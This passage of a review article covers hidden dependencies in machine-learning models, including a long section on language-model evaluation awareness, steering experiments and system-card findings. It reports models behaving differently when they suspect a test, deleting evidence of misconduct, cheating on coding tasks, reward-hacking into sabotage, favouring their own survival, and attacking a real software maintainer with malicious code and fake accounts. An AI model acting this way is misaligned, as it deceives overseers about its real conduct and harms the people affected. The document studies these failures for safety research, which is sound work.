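Here $y$ is the outcome, $g$ converts its probability into a risk score, and each $f$ is a curve or grid that a doctor can inspect. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these scores are also lower because the patients get more care and get it sooner.

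An expert can set a misleading contribution to zero or redraw its curve. This removes the false reassurance, but it doesn't reveal the true risk for an asthmatic patient at home, because the records contain hardly any such patients. Someone also has to notice the error. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. If good care had only reduced a large danger to a moderate one, the curve would still have shown asthma raising the risk, and doctors might well have accepted it.

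### When a model can properly use doctors' decisions

A model that depends on doctors' decisions can still be useful for tasks that come after them, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues say of their own models. A hospital estimating on Monday evening how many beds it will need on Friday can use every order doctors placed that day, because the estimate needn't change how they treat anyone. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, similarly describes the uncorrected pneumonia model as good for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under the care patients normally receive.

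Ward staff could also use such a model to decide which patients already under investigation for sepsis need attention first. Yang and colleagues accept such uses if developers test the model at that stage of care. An AUROC for the whole hospital wouldn't be enough, because many of its comparisons pair a patient under investigation with one whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, whereas ward staff need to distinguish among patients who all have the orders.

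The problem returns if the prediction changes the care it depends on. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model may still predict a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor responds by ordering more tests, those orders could raise the predicted risk again.

The meaning of a test order can also change. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in every new patient, an order for the test no longer indicates that a doctor is worried, and a model trained under the old practice could raise false alarms about healthy people.

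## Do language models behave safely because of cues found only in training and tests?

Developers test a language model's safety partly by placing it in invented situations where it could do harm. For example, they may give the model access to a company's files, tell it that an audit will soon expose its own misconduct, and give it a chance to delete the evidence first. Such scenarios often look staged, because the files contain exactly the facts that create the dilemma and the chance to misbehave comes at a convenient moment. Features like these, which suggest to the model that somebody is testing it, are called *evaluation cues*. If a model leaves the evidence in place partly because the situation looks like a test, the result is a poor guide to what it would do in a real company.

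The cue is in the same text as the rest of the model's input, so this would be an encoded dependency, like the dependency on warping in comma.ai's simulated images. This one is harder to remove because nobody can list every feature that makes a scenario look staged, and some real requests have the same features.

### What a model says, what it represents and what it does

Researchers call a model's recognition of tests *evaluation awareness*. They measure it in three ways, which often disagree.

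The easiest way to check whether models recognise tests is to search their answers and written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This gives a lower bound on how often they do, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also ask the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. These scores measure the ability to recognise a test when asked, but a model with that ability may never consider the question otherwise. The scores also depend partly on writing style. About 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed came from which model had written the replies.

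The second method uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to its next word). Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six openly available models. Each probe could separate test prompts from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's reading and the model's remarks was below 0.19. For four of the six models, a random pattern of activity did at least as well as the probe. So when a model doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it has missed the cue.

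A good probe score doesn't prove that a model recognises tests either. The test prompts in that study were school maths problems and questions about truthfulness and honesty, which differ from ordinary chat in many ways. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) checked how much of this apparent recognition comes from format alone by varying benchmark-style formatting independently of a prompt's actual purpose. They asked open models to tell tests from real use, and the best model's AUROC was only 0.622. One model that had scored 0.676 on ordinary conversations fell to 0.508 because it classified almost everything in a benchmark's format as a test.

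The third method measures whether behaviour changes when the cue becomes weaker or stronger. Researchers can edit the prompt, which gives a paired test, or change the model's internal activity directly, which is called *steering*. Broadly, they record the model's activity on prompts that describe a test and on matched prompts that describe real use, take the average difference, and add or subtract it while the model runs. Only this method can show that behaviour depends on the cue, because a model could recognise every test without changing its behaviour.

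### Models built to behave differently under test

Steering results are hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody has a record of how it would behave if it took the test for real use. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, got round this by training a model with a known difference in behaviour:

1. They continued the model's training on two sets of documents. One described the model as writing *type hints* (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a function expects) during tests but not in real use. The other described a particular cue as a sure sign of a test.
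2. They then trained the model to write type hints in test settings, using a method called expert iteration, in which a model learns from the best of its own attempts.

The resulting model wrote type hints more often in test settings than in deployment settings. When the researchers steered it away from its representation of tests, it behaved during tests as it would in deployment.

The steering pattern came from the original model, before any of this training. That model hadn't yet learned to connect tests with type hints, so the pattern is unlikely to have contained an instruction about type hints. The change in behaviour therefore probably came from weakening the model's representation of tests. This reasoning is less secure for real safety behaviour, because a developer's model may have learned about tests and about refusing harmful requests from the same material. In that case, no earlier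 version of the model would contain a pattern for one without the other.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a second purpose-built model, which produces a marker that researchers can count. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every set of prompts. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The paper notes that a developer can evaluate a model that is already deployed. A tester who tells a model that it is deployed may therefore leave much of the cue's effect in place. Steering worked less well than changing the prompt.

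### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in September 2025, includes all three kinds of measurement. In Anthropic's own audits, another model invents scenarios and plays the other parts. Sonnet 4.5 remarked on a suspected test, or refused because of one, in about 13 per cent of the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found such remarks in 16.6 per cent of its scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, an independent non-profit organisation, counted unambiguous references to being tested in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1.

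The three organisations used different scenarios, so their rates aren't comparable. The increase over older models is more informative. When the UK institute asked the models directly to classify settings as tests or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. It seems to have become more likely to mention that it may be in a test, without becoming much better at recognising tests.

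In its tests, Apollo found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, while other models deceived strategically up to 12 per cent of the time on some tasks. But in at least some cases Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested, and Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception.

Anthropic then suppressed patterns of internal activity that it associated with tests, fake material or fictional scenarios. It used three sets of prompts that tempt a model to do something harmful or deceptive.

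| Prompts | Normal responses that mentioned a test | Normal rate of misaligned actions | Rate under suppression | Claude Sonnet 4's normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented dilemmas | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one of the dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a company that had been sharing confidential techniques with students. A scan was about to expose this, but the model could delete the files without a record during a maintenance period. It normally refused emphatically, without mentioning a test. When one of the patterns was suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This is a sign that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour without appearing in the text.

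As a control, Anthropic applied ten randomly chosen patterns of the same strength, and none produced a misaligned action. That makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that strength would have had the same effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule out two other explanations, that the original patterns also encoded something about ethical behaviour or that the steering weakened the model's reasoning. The model that deleted the files skipped the deliberation that usually comes before such an action.

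The evidence from the sabotage prompts is weak, because even if suppression had no effect, three misaligned responses in 50 against none in another 50 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The increase on the dilemmas is more convincing, although eight or nine per cent was the highest rate among several patterns, and most of the others produced rates between zero and five per cent.

The normal score of zero on the dilemmas is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The model mentioned a test on more than 80 of the 100 prompts, which leaves fewer than 20 where it might have believed the situation was real. Even with no misaligned actions in 20 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Suppression was a way to get more information from the other prompts.

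Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on awareness of tests but that its improvement over Sonnet 4 was mostly real. Even with the most effective suppression of that awareness, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4 normally did. Outside the tests, Anthropic's staff had used early versions for ordinary programming, and a monitor that checked about a tenth of the model's actions there found no increase in worrying behaviour. This is good evidence about the model's behaviour in programming, but such work rarely gives a model a reason to delete evidence.

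Anthropic also ran fifty of the automated audits with suppression. In one, the model managed mining equipment and learned that toxic runoff was reaching three villages. It normally wrote that this looked like a test and refused to play the role. When Anthropic suppressed a pattern labelled "fake or suspicious content", the model kept maximising production while people fell ill. Across the audits, the extra misbehaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. Anthropic found no sign that suppression had led the model to pursue harmful goals of its own.

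This dependency may come from training. Anthropic found remarks about tests in its training records, mostly in exercises about high-stakes decisions by *agents* (models that carry out tasks by using tools). It suspects these remarks are linked to its expansion of safety training to scenarios that resemble the tests. If refusing is nearly always the right answer in a staged dilemma, a model can learn to refuse whenever a scenario looks staged. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this, since it mentioned tests less often than the final version and sometimes misbehaved without any steering. It misbehaved much more when its awareness of being tested was suppressed. But the final version behaved better than the earlier one under the same suppression, so training had improved more than its recognition of tests.

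### What later system cards report

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 and withheld the full results of a test suite about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained that the model mentioned being tested so often that the company didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model for the same reason.

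For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic ran suppression tests on its audits, on scenarios involving agents, on deception and flattery, and on biology questions. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the finding that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful developer instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar result in April 2026, with more cooperation with misuse but little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The summary also reports that internal signs of awareness appeared in about 29 per cent of transcripts, while the model voiced it in about 1 per cent of its turns. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more voiced awareness than in earlier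 models, but Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. As in earlier releases, one model has stricter safeguards for general use and the other has looser safeguards for approved users. An investigator program with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

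These figures aren't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 13 per cent, which counted visible remarks and refusals. They also don't show what the model chose to do. A model that recognises a test might refuse more firmly, or it might go along with a harmful request because it assumes the victims are fictional. cheema mainly criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Mythos 5.2's card therefore gives a better measure than Sonnet 4.5's of how often the model recognises a test, but less information about what the model would do if it didn't recognise one.

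An outside experiment fills a small part of this gap. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a programming task that offers a tempting way to cheat, with and without one added line describing the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
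| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This is a proper paired test, and the change for Fable 5.2 is large. It suggests that the model's honesty on this task depended heavily on a cue that a real customer would rarely give. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The table covers one task, and the added line reveals not only a test but also that somebody is measuring behaviour, which a model could read as a request not to cheat. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a different task, from a public benchmark with known flaws. Its low cheating rate of about 10 per cent over peralice's whole set of tasks may therefore overstate how honest it is elsewhere.

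### Does a mention of testing make models behave better?

The results from Claude suggest that mentioning a test should make models more careful and that calling a situation real should make them less careful. Nayan and colleagues tried both on 35 open models, using 200 harmful requests.

| Statement added to the harmful request | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
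| The situation is real | 12.2% |

The models became more careful either way, including when told the request was real. If their refusals had depended on taking the request for a test, that claim should have raised compliance. It seems more likely that any remark about the stakes encouraged refusal. Nayan and colleagues argue that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in use, but this result doesn't support that. The scores are sensitive to wording, but saying the situation is real shifts them in the opposite direction from what that argument predicts.

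In a few models, calling a request hypothetical instead raised compliance, by 30 percentage points in one of them. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, another model firmly refused 16.5 per cent of requests presented as real and 10.7 per cent of those presented as hypothetical. It fully complied at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.2 and 11.4 per cent), so the hypothetical framing mostly replaced refusals with ambiguous answers.

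Nayan and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they scored the responses. When a language model judged them, 21 of 140 combinations of model and wording showed a significant effect, but only one did under a simple search for refusal phrases. Their measures of awareness were also nearly unrelated, with one significant correlation out of 15, so a developer who reports a model's low score on one measure tells readers little about how it would score on the others.

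*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found one reason why the effects point in different directions. The researchers sorted one open model's remarks about tests by what the model took the test to be measuring. In some remarks, it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and in others, its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark than after the second. To check that the remark itself mattered, the researchers inserted a sentence of one kind or the other at the start of the reasoning in responses that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the expected direction.

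So a single rate of awareness can mislead in both directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions a test of its ability in 30 per cent of responses and a test of its boundaries in 10 per cent. A steering method that removed two thirds of the ability mentions and none of the boundary mentions would halve the total. The tester might then conclude that refusals don't depend on awareness, even though the method hadn't reduced the boundary mentions, which are the ones that go with refusal.

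A model might also behave worse because it mistakes a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted. An obvious explanation is that the model thought the project was part of the test.

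The institute tested this idea in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought no real person was involved. It isn't conclusive, because a staged scenario could include the same assurance, and the purpose-built model with the marker responded only weakly when told it was deployed. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also mentioned being tested more often, so, as with Sonnet 4.5, they may have behaved better because they suspected a test.

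### What suppression might be changing

Some researchers have found no sign that awareness of being tested was hiding bad behaviour in models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favour their own survival when they judge whether a newer system should replace them. The researchers used Hua and colleagues' method to suppress the models' awareness of being tested. They found no evidence that models had systematically distorted the scores by strategically toning down this bias.

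Steering needs access to a model's internal activity, and the check was inconclusive for two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in 42.6 per cent of its responses and showed self-preservation in only 12.7 per cent, which could mean either that it was really restrained or that it behaved well because it thought it was being tested. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mentioned tests in 10.1 per cent and showed self-preservation in 51.1 per cent. The comparison at least shows that a model can mention tests fairly often and still behave badly in them.

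If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't change its behaviour, that result is informative only if the suppression worked. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that steering Opus 4.6 made it say less about tests but often had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. Unchanged behaviour might then mean that the model's safety doesn't depend on test cues, or that those cues still affect it.

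When steering does change behaviour, reduced awareness of being tested may not be the cause. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026) points out that researchers usually assume that steering reduces awareness, which in turn changes behaviour. But the steering pattern may overlap with the model's representation of refusal. Subtracting the pattern would then weaken refusal directly, and the model would comply more often even if its awareness of tests had no effect on its behaviour.

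Suppose the pattern $v$ that researchers subtract is really a mixture,

$$v = v_{\text{test}} + k\,v_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $k$ is the amount of overlap. Any $k$ above zero makes the model less likely to refuse, and behaviour alone can't reveal how much of the change came from each part. Anthropic's ten random patterns don't settle the matter, because a random pattern would seldom contain much of $v_{\text{refusal}}$. A better control would subtract the part of the pattern related to refusal on its own, or remove it from the mixture and repeat the test.

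The November study also found individual neurons involved in both refusal and awareness of being tested, whether or not the model states that awareness. This overlap is in the model's fixed weights, so it isn't merely a flaw in a steering pattern. It could explain why models that are aware of being tested tend to behave more safely. It also makes the question harder to answer, because there may be no clean way to remove either the awareness or the refusal without affecting the other.

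Anthropic raises a related possibility about Opus 4.6, that recognising a suspicious situation may be part of how the model detects misuse. Someone who tries to trick a model into helping with a crime also writes an implausible story, so the same suspicion would protect the public in real use. If so, suppressing it disables a useful defence, and the extra misbehaviour wouldn't appear in deployment. If the model is instead reacting only to signs of a test, it would help real criminals more often than the tests suggest. thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is right. One way would be to compare how often the model refuses real attempts at misuse that contain no sign of a test, with and without suppression.

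Cues found only in training and tests change the behaviour of several models, sometimes substantially. In Claude models, the effect appears mostly in how readily they go along with harmful requests. There is much less evidence that a model which behaves well in tests has harmful aims that it would pursue once the cues are gone.

### Safety instructions that later disappear

An instruction that was present during training or testing can also be missing at deployment. Developers often place safety rules in the *system prompt*, text that comes before the user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Companies that build products on the model write their own system prompts, so a test on the website would overstate how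 safely the model behaves in products whose prompts lack those instructions. Anthropic documents the difference, but a company that read only the better score could miss it.

Some training methods remove the rules from the prompt on purpose. *Context distillation*, described in Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. In OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), a model reasons through requests with the company's safety rules in its prompt, and is then trained on that reasoning with the rules deleted.

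The model with the rules acts as a teacher that has extra information, but this need not create an imitation gap because the rules are the same every time. If $c$ stands for the fixed rules, the teacher's behaviour $\pi_T(a \mid o, c)$ varies only with the user's request $o$, which the student also has. A sufficiently capable student can therefore match the teacher exactly. There is still the ordinary risk of incomplete learning: the student may follow the rules well on requests like those in training and badly on unusual ones. A developer can check for this directly by running the finished model with and without the rules.

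Training with information that will be missing at deployment can also help developers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real training exercises. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour didn't develop. The prompts included this description only during training, but it affected how the model behaved without it.

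### Safety training that stayed in the chat window

In the same Anthropic study, safe behaviour depended on the setting. After the model had learned to misbehave, the researchers gave it standard safety training, which rewarded it for answering chat-like prompts in ways people would prefer. It then behaved well on tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned on agent tasks, where it used tools to carry out work.

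The chat format worked as a shortcut here. Safety training rewarded good behaviour only on chat-like prompts, so the model could learn to be safe in chats without learning to be safe in general. The agent tasks contained everything the model needed to recognise sabotage, unlike a camera image in which a car is hidden, but its safety training had never covered such situations. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

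A developer that tested this model only in conversation would have found nothing wrong. The result concerns safety directly and doesn't depend on interpreting steering. But the researchers deliberately gave the model the knowledge of cheating that started the problem, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Learning from a teacher that has the answer

In *self-distillation with privileged context*, the same model is used as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes extra material, such as the correct answer to a maths problem, and the student learns to match the teacher's responses from the problem alone. This differs from learning fixed safety rules because the answer changes with every problem.

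A student that can't solve a maths problem is as uncertain about the answer as if someone had hidden it, even though the problem in principle determines the answer. This is why the student in the earlier experiment with reference answers rescued far fewer faulty solutions than its teacher. A teacher that has the answer can also skip a check or state a result confidently, and the student may learn to write the same way without having the answer. This is a form of leakage, and a grader that looks only for a confident, well-formed argument could miss it.

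Penaloza and colleagues (February 2026) extended the idea to agents in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. They trained one model as both teacher and student on multi-step tasks, and gave the teacher information about a stronger model's successful actions. They aimed to pass on the stronger model's ability to complete such tasks, and the maths results concern reasoning, so neither set of results is evidence that self-distillation makes a model unsafe.

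The mechanism could affect safety if the extra material identified which requests were dangerous. Suppose a teacher's prompt included a note on whether each user had turned out to be malicious, and one in ten users who sent a certain ambiguous request were malicious. The teacher would refuse those users and help the rest. The student is given only the request, so it would learn to refuse about one time in ten, at random.

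## Which hidden dependencies can a review of inputs and training records find?

A note in a teacher's prompt about which users are malicious is easy to find, because somebody had to write the code that puts it there. Many other hidden dependencies also leave traces in code, configuration files or data records. Developers can look for them before running any tests by listing every signal used in training and testing and working out where each one will come from during deployment.

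### Listing the signals

The list needs to cover the policy, its teacher, its reward, its safety checks and the *test harness*, meaning the software, equipment and staff that run the tests. Teams usually document the policy's inputs, because the policy can't run without them, but they have less reason to document the rest. Yet a teacher's extra inputs can create an inherited dependency, a safety filter may need an exact speed, and a harness may do some of the driving, as Bench2Drive's default controller did.

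For each signal, the reviewers record who or what supplies it in deployment, when it arrives, how precise it is and what happens if it is absent. Missing values are often handled by a line of code that somebody wrote for convenience. It may substitute zero or repeat the last value received, and a network can't distinguish either from a real reading. If the code replaces a missing speed with zero, for example, the network receives the same speed input as when the robot is standing still.

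The table applies this to a hypothetical delivery robot that travels on pavements and crosses side roads. The robot learned in simulation by copying a teacher, and its makers then tested it on a closed track.

| Signal | Where it matters | Source in training or testing | Source in use | If it is absent or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own speed | Policy, safety filter | Simulator, exact | Wheel sensors, which read low when braking wheels skid | The filter allows too little distance for stopping |
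| Crossing signal | Policy | Simulator, no delay | City data feed, up to 3 seconds late | The software keeps the last value, which may be "walk" |
| Vehicles hidden by parked vans | Teacher | Simulator, exact | None | The student may cross without slowing |
| Distance to the nearest person | Reward | Simulator, exact | None needed | No effect, because the reward has no role after training |
| Emergency stop triggered by overhead cameras | Test harness | Test track | None | The robot may hit someone whom the track's cameras would have protected |
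| Permission to pass an obstacle | Policy | A colleague, within 2 seconds | A remote worker, sometimes after several minutes | The robot waits, perhaps in the road |

A review that checked only whether the robot receives the crossing signal would pass it even if the signal arrived late. Suppose the robot takes five seconds to cross, and cars get a green light six seconds after "walk" ends. In the simulator, a robot that sets off at the last moment of "walk" reaches the other side with a second to spare. If the signal arrives three seconds late, the robot can set off three seconds after "walk" has ended and still be in the road for two seconds after the cars get their green light. The makers could prevent this by timestamping every message and treating any more than half a second old as missing.

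### Where the labels came from

A list of signals can easily leave out the *labels*, the answers that training treats as correct. Reviewers need to trace each kind of label back to the person, instrument or program that produced it. For the first Epic sepsis model, tracing the labels would have led reviewers to doctors' orders.

comma.ai has described three labelling faults in openpilot. In 2017, the software tended to steer slightly to the right, and for months the engineers didn't know why. The network was learning to predict the car's path and the lane lines, and a separate program worked out the correct answers from sensor recordings, including those of a gyroscope. Gyroscopes usually have a small constant error, which the device measured and removed whenever it was at rest. Once the car set off, the device warmed up and the error changed, but the device never came to rest again, so nothing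 corrected it. The error changed with temperature in a similar way on every device. The labels were therefore all wrong in the same direction, and more data couldn't average the mistake out.

In 2019, some cars left their lane on clearly marked roads in bright daylight. The labelling software had mistaken sunlight reflected on the car's bonnet for a lane line, so the network learned to detect a line down the middle of the road. In 2020, drivers complained that openpilot crossed the inner line in long bends at night. The labelling software had been tracking edges that the car's headlights made on the lane lines. These edges move with the car, so the software misjudged how the car was turning.

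These wrong labels are a different problem from a policy relying on information it will later lack, but reviewers would look for both in the same way. A list of the network's inputs would have revealed none of the three faults. In each case, comma.ai traced the labels only after the fault had appeared on real roads. This is better evidence that tracing can explain a known problem than that it would find an unknown one.

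### Inputs that arrive too late

Reviewers can easily get the arrival time wrong, because a record's date may not be when anyone could first read it. American hospitals give each stay a set of standard diagnostic codes, mainly for billing, and finalise them only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three common types of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. The models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also had much more information about each patient. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

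The researchers then examined 100 widely cited studies that had built prediction models from the same public database or its previous version. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current hospital stay, 37 (40 per cent) used that stay's diagnostic codes as inputs. Both databases come with explicit warnings against this, so documentation alone didn't prevent the mistake. The sample covers only one family of databases, so this rate may not hold for medical models in general.

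Coders fill in the "present on admission" field after they have assigned the codes, so it also arrives too late to identify which codes are safe to use. Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing the moment of prediction first and then using only entries that the record system had stored by that moment. They also want every paper to include a short *variable availability statement* giving the source of each kind of input and the assumptions about its timing.

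### When training code and running code differ

An input can have the right name, source and timing and still differ between training and use, because different code prepares it. comma.ai made one such mistake four times. openpilot has supported various cameras and mountings, and some of them supplied smaller images than the network expected. The software filled the gap with a border, a step called *padding*. In one example, the training code made the border by repeating pixels from the edge of the picture, while the code in the car filled it with zeros, which appeared as a green band. (Many video formats store each pixel as one brightness value and two colour values, and three zeros in such a format produce green, not black.)

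The network's outputs were worse in the car than in the tests during training. The network had come to rely on the border's usual appearance, even though the border, unlike the warping in comma.ai's simulator, contained almost no information about the road.

comma.ai explains that the code for training and the code for the car were completely separate, that both changed often, and that its tests did little to check that they matched. Each produced an image of the right size, so neither had any reason to report an error. An engineer reviewing either one alone would have found sensible code, and a list of inputs would have had the same entry, "camera image", for both.

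A more reliable check is to run one raw camera frame through both sets of code and compare the results number by number. Any difference larger than rounding error needs an explanation. Using the same code in both places is even better, if the hardware allows it.

Changing hardware can also make old code harmful. comma.ai wrote software to correct a phone camera's focus when the car braked or accelerated, then switched to phones that didn't need the correction. Nobody re-evaluated the software, and it blurred the image whenever the car changed speed sharply. A review is therefore valid only for the devices and code versions it covered.

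### What surveys of leakage have counted

Scientists have surveyed leakage more widely than the other problems in this review. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 fields that together identified errors in 294 papers, with leakage in every field. It divides leakage into eight types in three groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
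|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mix | No separate test set; preparing both sets together; choosing inputs with both sets; duplicates across the sets | Copying rare cases to balance the data before splitting it |
| Inputs are not legitimate | A single type, because the answer depends on the task | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Test data don't represent the cases of interest | Test data from before the training data; related samples in both sets; a biased sample | Testing on patients whose other images were in the training data |

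Of the kinds of data leakage, illegitimate inputs are the closest to hidden dependencies. Mixing training and test data usually inflates the test score instead, so the deployed model has all its inputs but performs worse than its developers expected. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page included 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Only seven of the list's 41 entries mention illegitimate inputs, so the total is not a count of models that relied on missing information.

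Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is a *model info sheet* with 21 questions. In their answers, researchers have to argue that the training and test data never mixed, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases the scientific claim is about. They can justify a group of inputs together, as long as the justification covers every input in it.

Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on four papers about predicting civil wars and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in all four. But they already knew the errors, so the trial is weak evidence that the sheet would work for a researcher who doesn't. They also warn that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that incorrect answers could give reviewers false confidence.

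Later surveys suggest that leakage remains common. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found it in 57 per cent of the papers it reviewed on language models and computer security. A Princeton thesis, *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, used language models to search five million papers and doubled the number known to have leakage.

Some types of leakage distort test scores far more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested them on 2,047 tabular data sets. Calculating the averages and ranges for rescaling from the whole data set, which textbooks warn against, changed the AUROC by at most 0.005. Choosing the best of several models by their test results raised it by 0.040 on average. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found a similar pattern in 600 paired comparisons. Rescaling this way had almost no effect, copying some test cases into the training data added 0.015,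 and using test labels to prepare an input added 0.024.

Neither study included inputs recorded after the outcome, such as the hospital codes. Their rankings can help a team to decide which errors in its test procedure to fix first, but not to estimate the harm from an input that will be missing at deployment.

Automatic tools have a similar gap. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that finds overlapping data, shared preparation steps and repeated use of the same test set. Such a tool can follow data through a program, but the program usually does not record when a hospital finalises a diagnosis, so someone who knows how the hospital works has to supply that information.

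### What safety standards require

Safety standards for automated vehicles require parts of this review, mostly in general terms. One of them, UL 4600, is now in its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It is built around a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision or intervention in normal operation, so a developer can't base the argument on an attentive driver, the way Uber in effect did in Tempe. Its scope also includes physical attacks that damage sensors, according to GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard's lists of points to consider are deliberately incomplete, and developers are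 expected to add whatever else matters for their own vehicle.

ISO 21448, the June 2022 standard on intended functionality, includes evaluating the remaining risk, deciding whether to recommend release, and watching for further problems once vehicles are in use.

The closest match to the review described here is the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024). *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a program that detects stop signs. The developers must define the program's inputs, including details such as image size and resolution. They must also identify differences between the development and deployment environments and evaluate how those differences could affect safety. Both requirements would cover comma.ai's mismatched borders.

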